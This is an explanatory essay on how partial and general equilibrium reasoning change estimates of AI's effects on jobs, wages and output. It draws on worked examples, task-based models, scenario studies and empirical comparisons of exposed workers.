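# General and Partial Equilibrium Reasoning About AI's Economic Effects

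## What is the difference between a partial and a general equilibrium estimate?

Partial and general equilibrium analysis are two ways of estimating what a change does to an economy once people have responded to it. In a partial equilibrium analysis, the economist follows one market, such as translation, until supply meets demand again, and holds the rest of the economy fixed. In a general equilibrium analysis, all markets adjust together, including those for labour and capital (machines, buildings, software).

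The distinction is more than a century old and now comes up often in arguments about AI. Someone measures how much time AI saves on a task, or how many jobs consist of tasks that AI can do, and extrapolates to the whole economy. Economists object that prices, wages, investment and the allocation of workers will change in response. They raise this objection to forecasts of mass unemployment, to large estimates of productivity gains, and to the idea that AI could make the economy grow many times faster than it does today. But the objection alone doesn't establish whether the original estimate was too large or too small.

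### Fixed prices, one market, all markets

The simplest estimate is a fixed-price count, which involves no equilibrium. An analyst finds that AI can do half the work in an occupation, multiplies that share by the number of people in the occupation, and reports the result as jobs lost. The analyst assumes that prices, wages and the quantities customers buy don't change.

Economists associate partial equilibrium with the English economist Alfred Marshall. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), he presented it as necessary because human powers are limited. The economist breaks up a complex question and shuts the inconvenient causes "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus", Latin for "other things being equal". Marshall wrote that a narrower question allows a more exact answer, but one that corresponds less closely to real life. He meant economists to set these causes aside only temporarily and bring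 more of them back at each step.

His example of the fishing trade shows that an increase in demand can raise or lower the price, depending on what is held constant. If a cattle disease makes people eat fish instead of meat for a few years, the number of trained fishermen hardly changes, so the price of fish must rise far enough to bring old boats back into use and keep sailors at home to fish. If the taste for fish lasts a generation, more people grow up as fishermen, and boatbuilding expands and becomes better organised. The normal price may then end up lower than it was at the start, provided the sea holds enough fish.

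General equilibrium goes back to the French economist Léon Walras. According to Econlib's *Leon Walras*, hardly anyone before him had tried to explain how the markets for many different goods settle into one consistent set of prices. Walras described these markets with a system of simultaneous equations, and argued that it had a solution because there were as many equations as unknown prices and quantities. He knew that a real economy might never reach that solution, so he imagined a process of trial and error in which someone calls out a price, people state how much they would buy or sell, and the price changes until the two amounts match. Nobody trades until then, which is highly unrealistic. Many general equilibrium estimates still have a similar weakness, because they describe where the economy settles but leave out the years in between.

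The Encyclopedia.com entry *Marshall, Alfred* defends Marshall's method, arguing that it helps little to hear that "everything depends on everything else" and that a bad partial model should be replaced with a better one. That is sound advice for studying an import duty on one commodity. But Marshall himself relied on the good taking up only a small part of a household's budget, so that ignoring everything else would cause only a tiny error. A technology that changes the cost of writing, programming and bookkeeping within the same few years may not meet that condition.

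### A worked example: 100,000 translators

In a hypothetical country, 100,000 translators all earn the same wage, and their time is the only cost of a translation. AI then halves the hours each document takes and costs almost nothing to use. Wages stay the same and translation agencies compete, so the price of a document also halves.

The fixed-price count is quick. Customers order the same documents, each takes half the hours, and 50,000 jobs disappear.

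But a lower price brings in more orders. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If that elasticity is a constant, ε, halving the price multiplies the number of documents by 2^ε. Each document needs half as much labour as before, so employment becomes 100,000 × 2^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Documents ordered (before AI: 100) | Translators employed |
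|---|---|---|
| 0 (same result as the fixed-price count) | 100 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 70,700 |
| 1 | 200 | 100,000 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141,400 |

The technology is the same in every row. The rows differ only in how customers respond to the price, and the loss of 50,000 jobs is the case in which they don't respond at all. No single row would apply to a whole country. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* describes the trade as a collection of sub-markets, from video games to legal documents to instructions for mountain-bike parts. A court that must translate every exhibit will not order more when the price drops, while a small exporter might translate its whole catalogue for the first time.

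People often say "first-order effect" when they mean the first-round effect, the immediate one before anyone responds. In mathematics, a first-order approximation is a formula that is accurate for small changes and drops terms in the square and higher powers of the change. The first-round effect on translators is a loss of 50,000 jobs. The first-order approximation to the partial equilibrium answer includes the customers' response. It multiplies the cut in hours by one minus the elasticity, so with an elasticity of 0.5 it gives a loss of 25,000 jobs. The exact loss is 29,300. If AI had cut the hours by only 1 percent, the first-round loss would have been 1,000 jobs, the approximation 500 and the exact answer 501.

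A first-order result can include general equilibrium effects. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses "first order" in this mathematical sense to describe how a shock to one group of workers spreads to the wages of others who compete with them for tasks. Hulten's theorem, which gives the effect of a small productivity gain on total output, is first-order in the same sense.

### Why the number of tasks in a job matters

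In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that elasticity of demand is one of two things that determine what happens to a job. He gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm keeps one worker and dismisses nine. If demand is elastic enough (an elasticity above 1), the firm hires more workers.

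The other factor is the number of distinct tasks in the job, which Imas calls its dimensionality. He draws on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which output is the product of the quality of every task, so one failure can ruin the whole, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a worker divides the day evenly over n tasks and does each at quality q, so that output is q^n. The firm then automates k of them at quality θ. The worker now has the whole day for the other n − k tasks, and the quality of each rises to q × n/(n − k). Output goes up whenever θ exceeds q × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k). With ten tasks and one of them automated, the threshold is about 0.39q. Because the worker does the other nine tasks better, output rises even if the machine does its task at only two-fifths of the worker's old quality, and pay typically rises too.

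That benefit disappears when no tasks remain. Imas adds that firms have the most reason to automate jobs with very few tasks. Suppose automating a task costs a firm $10 million. If nineteen other tasks in the job still need a person, the firm spends the money and still pays the salary. It saves the salary only when it automates the last task. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, though AI can already help with far more of a consultant's work. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that a job with many tasks might grow steadily more valuable until outside progress has automated all but the last task, and then disappear almost immediately.

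The argument is persuasive where tasks' contributions to output multiply, so that doing one task badly spoils the rest. If the contributions add up instead, extra time on the remaining tasks brings a smaller gain.

### Letting the other markets move

Every estimate so far is partial equilibrium, including the row with 141,400 translators. Each one holds wages fixed and leaves out where the customers' money came from and where the displaced translators went.

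Because labour is the only cost, spending on translation changes in proportion to employment. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 29 percent less than before, and what they save equals the former wages of the 29,300 people who lost their jobs. Much of that money becomes wages again if they spend it on restaurant meals or home care, but much less does if they spend it on electricity. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend 41 percent more on translation and have to take that money from other uses, so part of the gain of 41,400 jobs comes at the expense of other trades. Cheaper production can also increase demand for related products, as the US Council of Economic Advisers noted in the White House report *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An exporter with a translated catalogue, for example, may need more warehouse staff.

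If all 29,300 displaced translators become office administrators in a country that already has 200,000, the supply of administrators grows by about 15 percent. Administrators' wages then fall by about 13 percent if employers' total spending on them stays the same. If the translators instead spread across occupations with 20 million workers, the fall is 0.15 percent. Either way, the translators who stayed have worse alternatives than before, so they accept lower pay. Translation then becomes even cheaper and orders rise, which saves some of the jobs. In the elastic case, agencies must attract people from other work, so pay rises, the price falls by less than half, and employment stays below 141,400. Whether demand is elastic or not, flexible wages make the change in employment smaller because part of the adjustment happens through pay.

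Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, built a general equilibrium model around these movements. In a simplified version, an occupation's wage falls relative to others if machines substitute for its workers more readily than customers respond to its lower prices, and rises if the customers' response is stronger. The gap is larger when changing occupation is harder, and if people could move freely, all wages would change alike. Applying the full model to large language models, they calculate that real wages rise in every occupation, least for scientific technicians and administrative workers. In an extended version with unemployment, total real income rises by 8.7 percent.

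That figure deserves as much scrutiny as any count of lost jobs. Carpena and Galle estimated how readily workers change occupation, but they took the demand and substitution elasticities, which determine the direction of the relative wage effects, from outside evidence. They also assume that producers can turn the economy's final good into machines at a constant rate, so the price of machines relative to that good doesn't rise when firms want more of them.

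The assumption leaves out the market for computing power, which matters for AI. If thousands of businesses want computing power at once, its rental price can rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, point out that the gain from automation comes from replacing labour with cheaper capital. When capital costs more, firms save less by automating, and people keep doing some tasks for longer. Over time, investment may expand the supply, much as Marshall's fishing fleet grew, and bring the price down again.

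Pay also depends on who can do the work that remains. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that if AI takes over the simple parts of an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people qualify, and wages rise. If it takes over the hardest parts, more people qualify and enter the occupation, and wages tend to fall even though productivity has risen. Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a tool that only helps workers do their tasks can lower their real wages when demand for those tasks is inelastic.

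Finally, AI may change wages or hours more than the number of jobs. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar reasons that most households need someone to work in order to consume, so about as many people may work as before, although the transition can still hurt. On a panel of economists convened by the *Wall Street Journal*, five expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a net gain. Chandar was among the five, but his reason had little to do with displacement. He expects that over some fifty years AI will make people rich enough, partly through income from capital, that fewer of them choose to work.

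### The task-based model

Much of the recent research analyses these opposing forces with a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and firms assign each one to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's example, producing a shirt involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts and arranging transport. Automation widens the set of tasks that capital can do.

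When capital takes over a task, demand for labour falls, which is called the displacement effect. But the firm automates because it saves money, and lower costs and higher output raise the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do, which is called the productivity effect. Either effect can be larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that workers are most at risk from "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are just good enough to replace people and save very little. A much more productive machine displaces as many workers from the task it takes over, but it makes the rest of the economy richer by more. New tasks for labour, such as software development after the arrival of computers, always raise the demand for labour in this model.

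When there are several industries, activity can also shift between them, which can raise or lower total demand for labour. American agriculture made up about a third of the economy when horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread. Between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of the value produced on farms fell from 33 to 17 percent. Total demand for labour still rose as activity moved into industry, which used far more labour for each dollar of output. New factory jobs also helped to lift labour's share in industry from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. A fixed-price count of threatened farm work in 1850 could have been accurate for farms and still left out the shift to industry and the rise in total demand for labour.

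Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks have offset less of the displacement in recent decades. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. They infer both effects from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs cannot explain, and they assume competitive markets. If firms gained the power to raise mark-ups, some of the estimated displacement may reflect that instead of automation.

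## Why does a count of exposed jobs not give the number of jobs lost?

The best-known count of exposed work comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which used a database that divides 1,016 US occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would save a person a significant amount of time at the same quality. By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half.

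The 2023 percentages are out of date because AI can do far more now, but the definition behind them still matters because people keep misreading it. A task counts as exposed whether AI helps a person do it faster or could do it alone. Eloundou and colleagues didn't separate the two cases or predict when firms would adopt the technology. The count also depends heavily on which software is included. Their human raters put the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed at 3 percent for the language model alone, and at up to 49 percent with other generative models and extra software. In a workforce of 160 million, those shares amount to about 5 million and up to 78 million people.

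*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (October 2025), written by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff for the Senate HELP Committee, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years, including 64 percent of accountants and 40 percent of registered nurses. The staff gave ChatGPT the federal government's job descriptions and asked which tasks AI and automation could perform. They wrote that nobody knows what will happen and presented the figure as one potential future. But the method, as they describe it, is a fixed-price count, which assumes that if machines could do 40 percent of nursing, there would be 40 percent fewer nurses.

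Other published estimates are much lower. Gonzalez (2026) reports that around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement. Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* describes a J.P. Morgan Wealth Management scenario in which 24 million knowledge-worker jobs worldwide are at risk, though the bank thinks it more likely that people's tasks will change.

### Wages and the price of machines

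In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation changes the wage by the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. Both appear in a simple identity: the average wage equals output per worker times labour's share of income. For small percentage changes,

change in wage ≈ change in output per worker + change in labour's share

The average wage equals output per worker times labour's share of income. Automation normally raises output per worker and lowers labour's share. Suppose output per worker rises by 8 percent. If labour's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, the wage rises by 2.6 percent, but if it falls to 54 percent, the wage drops by 2.8 percent. The identity holds in any economy, so it can't be used on its own to predict whether the wage will rise or fall.

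A count of exposed jobs does not give the number of jobs lost, largely because it leaves out how easily firms can get more capital. The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed in 2019 that if capital is available at an unchanged return, new technology cannot lower the average wage. AI makes production cheaper at the old wage and the old rental price of machines. Competition pushes the prices of goods down to the new, lower cost, so a given income buys more. The owners of machines still earn their old return, so the whole gain goes to workers, however many tasks the machines have taken over. Because the result concerns only the average wage, translators could still lose while electricians gain.

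But if demand for machines pushes up their rental price, the owners keep part of the gain. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put this into a formula, again a first-order approximation:

change in wage ≈ m × d × a − ⅔ × change in the rental price of capital

Here m is the share of people's tasks that AI affects, d is the fraction of instances of those tasks (one contract review is an instance) in which AI is used, and a is the cost saving per instance, in logarithms. The ⅔ is capital's 40 percent of income divided by labour's 60 percent.

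In their "substantial" scenario for 2030, m is 30 percent and d is 40 percent, so AI performs 12 percent of all instances, some of them together with a worker. The saving a is 0.45, which means that the cost of an instance falls by 36 percent. The product of the three is 0.054, so the wage rises by 5.5 percent if the rental price stays where it was. Korinek and colleagues assume instead that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental price. The rental price then ends up 4.6 percent higher, and the wage gain shrinks to 1.9 percent. (The approximation gives 2.4 percent.)

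The number of tasks that workers lose affects the wage in this formula only through the rental price. When a machine takes over a task, the task's whole wage bill goes to capital, whether the machine saves 36 percent or almost nothing. That is why Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technologies are the worst kind for workers. Suppose AI performs the same 12 percent of instances but saves only 10 percent on each. Firms still want nearly as many machines, so the rental price rises by about 4.5 percent under Korinek and colleagues' approximate equations. The offsetting gain is now only about 1 percent, and the wage falls by 1.7 percent.

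The economist Benjamin Jones concludes in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that if AI takes over a task, workers should hope it is vastly better at the task than they are. In the 18th century, 80 to 90 percent of US workers farmed. Fewer than 2 percent do now, and real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4, because transport, processing and shop work have improved much less than harvesting. Spending and jobs go to these bottlenecks.

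The farming example covers two centuries, which gave capital time to accumulate and families time to move. Jones also describes a faster change, in which threshing machines took away the winter work of English farm labourers, who smashed the machines and burned buildings in 1830. Areas with plenty of other jobs had few or no riots. He adds that if AI ever did everything better than people, no bottleneck would remain and nearly all income would go to the owners of the machines.

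### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. They divide workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62 percent of employment) and all others, and assume that AI affects only the tasks of the first group. The table compares the economy in 2030 with the same economy without AI, except where noted.

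| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instances performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage of people with jobs | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
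| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI takes part in about a fifth of all cognitive work, but cognitive employment falls by only about 4 percent because most of the people whose tasks disappear end up doing other cognitive work. Of every 1,000 tasks that people did before, 624 were cognitive. AI automates 90 of them and helps people with another 30, and about 22 new cognitive tasks appear. That leaves people with 556 cognitive tasks out of 932 in total. If the same workforce spreads evenly over these tasks, the cognitive share of employment goes from 62.4 to 59.7 percent, a fall of a little over 4 percent.

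Korinek and colleagues assume this spreading-out. They hold the labour force fixed, and in their model everyone who wants work eventually finds it. Unemployment arises only during the transition, because wages for cognitive work fall slowly and a software engineer can't become an electrician overnight. So the model can show how severe the transition might be, but not whether the economy would permanently need fewer workers. It also assumes, generously, that workers who change occupations earn the full wage of the new one from the first day.

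In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity in the work it touches, 90 percent of its use is automation, and no new tasks appear. GDP grows by 15.4 percent a year by 2030. The average wage rises by 9.7 percent, but this covers only people who have jobs, and about 8 percent fewer people have one, so total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

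For the same AI, the number of jobs lost in this scenario depends heavily on how fast wages adjust, and Korinek and colleagues write that economists have no agreed value for that speed. If cognitive wages can fall freely, they drop by 42 percent and cognitive employment is only 1.3 percent lower than in mid-2026, so a count of lost jobs would miss the harm from lower pay. If wages are very sticky, cognitive pay ends up 2.8 percent higher, but employment falls by 28.5 percent and nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed.

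The supply of capital matters about as much. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI if the capital stock grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental price, and 30.1 percent higher if the return on capital never changes. Korinek and colleagues' middle value, 3 percent growth for each 1 percent rise, is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that the capital is mostly computing equipment, which a world market can finance and builders can install within a year or two. That is plausible for servers, but power stations and transmission lines often take longer.

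### Other models, other answers

Models that let wages and prices adjust still disagree. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates a general equilibrium model on the careers of Americans in a long-running survey. Workers in the model have five kinds of skill, learn on the job and choose an occupation each period. AI can automate a task or speed it up, as in other models, but it can also simplify the task so that people with less skill can do it well.

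With moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent, almost entirely because of simplification. The occupations that gain the most employment are often the ones whose relative wages fall the most, in line with Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise. Employment growth in an occupation therefore doesn't prove that its workers are doing well.

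These results assume that everyone uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt then added a cost of adopting it, which they estimated from current use and which is highest for less skilled workers. With this cost included, the average wage gain dropped from 28 percent to 0.3 percent, while inequality still fell by 15 percent. If adoption costs fall over the coming years, as they have for most software, the actual wage gain may be somewhere between 0.3 and 28 percent. Their model can't predict unemployment, because every worker in it always has an occupation.

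In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2025) model unemployment in an economy where people need time to find jobs and AI improves by learning from the workers who use it. AI makes those workers more productive, but if a worker and employer renegotiate pay and can't agree, AI replaces the worker. With their preferred parameter values, productivity more than triples and employment ends up 23 percent lower, with about half of the loss in the first five years.

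In the same model's other possible outcome, AI keeps improving without limit, workers' productivity rises so fast that replacing them is unprofitable, and employment rises slightly. Wang and Wong find that plausible changes in their parameters, such as a moderately higher cost of replacing a worker, can make both outcomes possible. They set some of these parameters using data from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Clients there can stop hiring freelancers at once, whereas cutting permanent staff is much harder, so the speed of job loss in particular may not carry over to the whole economy.

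The 23 percent loss and the 28 percent wage gain come from models with different assumptions, so they are not competing estimates of the same quantity. Althoff and Reichardt assume there is no unemployment, while Wang and Wong include a mechanism that produces it. Each result helps trace what follows from its assumptions, but letting more markets adjust does not by itself make either one a better forecast than an exposure count.

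### The spiral with "no natural brake"

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story about mass job loss that alarmed stock market investors. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen by 38 percent. Citrini Research calls it a scenario and not a prediction. In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs in the same way, and AI keeps improving. The memo describes this as a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

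Citrini Research follows displaced workers into other markets, which goes beyond a count that holds prices fixed. In its account, a product manager who earned $180,000 becomes an Uber driver earning $45,000. Hundreds of thousands of people like her push down pay in service jobs, and some can no longer afford their mortgages.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that the brake exists and "it's called prices". He thinks Citrini Research forgot how customers respond when a service becomes cheap. He also objects to the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy, because every dollar of output is somebody's income, and capital owners spend or invest theirs.

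In an example from Citrini Research's memo, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. The employees have lost $30 million. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, who pay chipmakers, builders and power companies. The other half goes to customers through lower prices or shareholders through higher profits. Total spending falls only if these recipients spend less of the money than the employees did, or hold it for longer before spending it. That can happen, since rich shareholders tend to save more than office workers, but in the memo companies also spend record profits on AI.

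The trading firm Citadel Securities proposed that the rising price of computing power would also slow automation, because some tasks would be cheaper for people to do (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Capital becomes about 16 percent more expensive to rent and cognitive workers become 11.5 percent cheaper, but AI, which started out 55 percent cheaper than a person, is still about 40 percent cheaper. On these numbers, the effect slows automation but doesn't stop it. A shortage of computing power in particular could have a larger effect, which their model doesn't capture because it treats all capital alike.

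Albrecht's reply also doesn't remove all of the danger. Output equals income in a depression too, because production falls until it matches what people are willing to buy. Lower prices restore demand only if they come quickly, and employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff. Debts don't shrink when prices fall, so the former product manager owes the same mortgage on a quarter of her old salary. Albrecht accepts that panics and downward spirals sometimes happen, but says that anyone predicting one needs a specific reason why the forces that usually stop them would fail, and that Citrini Research gives none. The mortgage losses seem like a possible reason, though a central bank could offset part of them by cutting interest rates early.

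Wages can also lag behind output without any collapse in spending. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per head grew while wages stagnated.

Korinek and colleagues' model can't settle the dispute over the spiral because it leaves out sticky prices and the falls in demand that come with them. They state that job losses in the model therefore can't reduce spending and cause further job losses. Unemployment still reaches 11.9 percent in their extreme scenario, where AI performs 30 percent of all task instances by 2030 and GDP is a third higher. That is higher than in Citrini Research's memo, and it happens only because wages fall slowly and people need time to change occupation. Albrecht wrote that stories about software companies can't get the economy to 10 percent unemployment, but AI this capable could, even without a spiral.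 If nearly one in five cognitive workers were out of a job, some fall in their spending would be hard to avoid, and it would push unemployment above 11.9 percent unless other people's spending made up for it.

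## Can effects measured on some tasks and workers be scaled up to the whole economy?

By 2026, economists could measure what had happened to workers whose tasks AI can do, instead of relying only on exposure counts and models. Most studies of this kind compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, which gives the difference between the two groups but not the total change across the economy.

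### The missing intercept

Suppose half of a country's workers are highly exposed to AI, and AI reduces employment in that half by 10 percentage points relative to the other half. At least four outcomes fit that measurement.

| Effect on the exposed half | Effect on the other half | Effect on total employment |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0 | −5% |
| 0 | +10% | +5% |
| −15% | −5% | −10% |
| −5% | +5% | 0 |

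In the second row, AI makes people richer, and their extra spending creates jobs in the unexposed half. In the third, spending falls and both halves are worse off. In the last, five of every hundred exposed workers move to the unexposed half, and the comparison counts each of them twice, as a loss in the exposed half and a gain in the unexposed half. Anyone who multiplies the gap between the halves by the number of exposed workers assumes that the first row describes the economy.

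Economists call this problem the missing intercept, after the equation that they usually estimate:

change in a group's employment = constant + b × the group's exposure + error

The slope b measures the gap between groups. Any effect AI has on all groups equally goes into the constant, or intercept, along with population growth, interest rates and everything else that happened in those years, so researchers can't separate out AI's share. If a government assigned AI to occupations by lottery, researchers could be sure that AI had caused the gap, but they still wouldn't know AI's total effect.

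### A 19 percent gap among young workers

A much-discussed gap of this kind is in the employment of Americans aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

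That doesn't mean AI has eliminated 19 percent of their jobs, because the payroll records don't show how many jobs young people would have had without AI. Of every 100 young employees in 2022, 57 worked in the more exposed occupations. By 2026 those 57 jobs had become about 51, and the other 43 had become about 47, making 98 in total. If both groups would have grown by 10 percent without AI, there would now be 110 jobs, so AI has reduced young people's employment by 12 jobs. If both would have shrunk by 2 percent, there would be 98 jobs with or without AI, and AI has only changed which occupations young people enter.

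Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if they lost 12 percent of their jobs, that would be little more than 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no evidence of economy-wide displacement.

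They present the gap as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect, though several details point towards AI. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to Anthropic's AI model Claude instead of working on them with it. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has hardly diverged, so very little of the adjustment has come through that part of wages.

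Other details count against a simple AI explanation. In a related comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but controlling for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees halves the estimate. Education could be a separate cause, or AI could be affecting employment through it, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI diagnosis flawed when an earlier version of the study put the relative decline at 16 percent. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their estimate, but their measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly picks up effects on goods-producing industries.

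The gap may also be specific to the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but by 2 points in a national survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that some of the young people missing from ADP's firms may have found work at firms outside the sample. If so, part of the apparent loss is workers moving to other firms, as in the last row of the table.

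### When the comparison group changes too

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate how far a measured gap between groups of workers can be from the total effect. They studied US automation between 1980 and 2016, mostly robots, specialised machinery and software. They compared 500 groups of workers, defined by education, age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell about 12 percent and its hours worked per adult fell 8.2 percent, relative to other groups.

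The average worker lost 17 percent of their tasks to automation, so scaling up the wage result would suggest that automation cut the average wage by about 20 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that, in general equilibrium, it raised the average wage by 4.4 percent.

Much of the difference is the productivity effect, which helped all groups, so the first estimate leaves it in the constant. The first estimate also leaves out ripple effects. Workers who lose their tasks compete for other groups' tasks and push down those groups' wages. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a group bears only about 45 percent of a direct fall in demand for its labour. The rest passes to others, mainly people of similar education and age. They estimate that automation lowered high-school graduates' wages by 4.3 percent, and would have lowered them by 10.1 percent if these workers hadn't been able to compete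 for other tasks. College graduates gained 17.6 percent, less than they would have gained without the extra competition. Because automation also affects less exposed groups in this way, they are a poor substitute for a group that the technology never reached.

The 4.4 percent figure has its own weaknesses. It assumes that automation saved 30 percent of the cost of each task, a number taken from industrial robots and applied to every industry. If the saving was 15 percent, the average wage gain would be roughly half as large. The model also holds the rental price of capital constant, and Caselli and Manning showed that new technology cannot lower the average wage under that condition. The model would therefore have produced a positive sign whatever the data. When Acemoglu and colleagues add the other forces in the model, such as new tasks and rising mark-ups, it predicts average wage growth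 of 28 percent over the period. Actual growth, adjusted for changes in the make-up of the workforce, was about 5 percent. The model does better on differences between groups, explaining about half of them.

For AI itself, even the sign of the total effect on employment is uncertain. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States from 2010 to 2021, when AI mostly meant machine learning, speech recognition and similar tools. The share of people in work fell by 1.25 percentage points more in areas at the 75th percentile of exposure than in areas at the 25th. Huang then built a general equilibrium model of these areas that reproduces the measured gaps. In that model, one more AI-using firm per thousand changes the national share of people in work by anything from −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much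 money AI saves. Displacement dominates when the savings are small, as with Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technologies, but employment rises with savings of 27 percent.

The answer can also depend on whether researchers compare occupations within firms or across the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023, so its data also largely predate generative AI. Within firms, employment in the best-paid occupations, which were also the most exposed, fell by about 3.5 percent relative to the worst-paid. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed many people in these occupations, so the occupations' share of total employment rose slightly. Food preparation lost share even though AI hardly affects its tasks, because its employers used little AI and grew more slowly. A comparison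 between firms cannot rule out that some of the adopters' growth came at the expense of competitors.

### Hulten's theorem

Total output is easier to scale up, thanks to a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output as follows:

percentage gain in output ≈ the activity's share of spending × percentage gain in productivity

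If bookkeeping takes up 2 percent of spending and becomes 5 percent more productive, total output rises by 0.1 percent, the product of the two numbers. This is a general equilibrium result, even though the formula contains no elasticities and nothing about who changes jobs. Those adjustments are left out because they are too small to matter.

In an efficient economy, an extra hour of work is worth the same everywhere. If it were worth more in restaurants than in bookkeeping, moving someone between them would raise total output, and an efficient economy has already made all such moves. So when a few bookkeepers become restaurant managers after a small improvement, the bookkeeping lost is worth almost exactly as much as the restaurant work gained. Price changes also cancel out, because cheaper bookkeeping transfers money from bookkeepers to their customers, which matters a great deal to both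 but doesn't change the total.

This argument fails if the economy is inefficient to begin with. Suppose a factory pays $40 an hour to people whose work would be worth $30 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $35. The factory saves $5 an hour by automating, but the economy loses $5 because it spends $35 on a machine to free up work worth $30. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that firms may automate to avoid paying wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. Hulten's formula would count such automation as a gain. It would also overstate the gain if displaced workers stayed unemployed.

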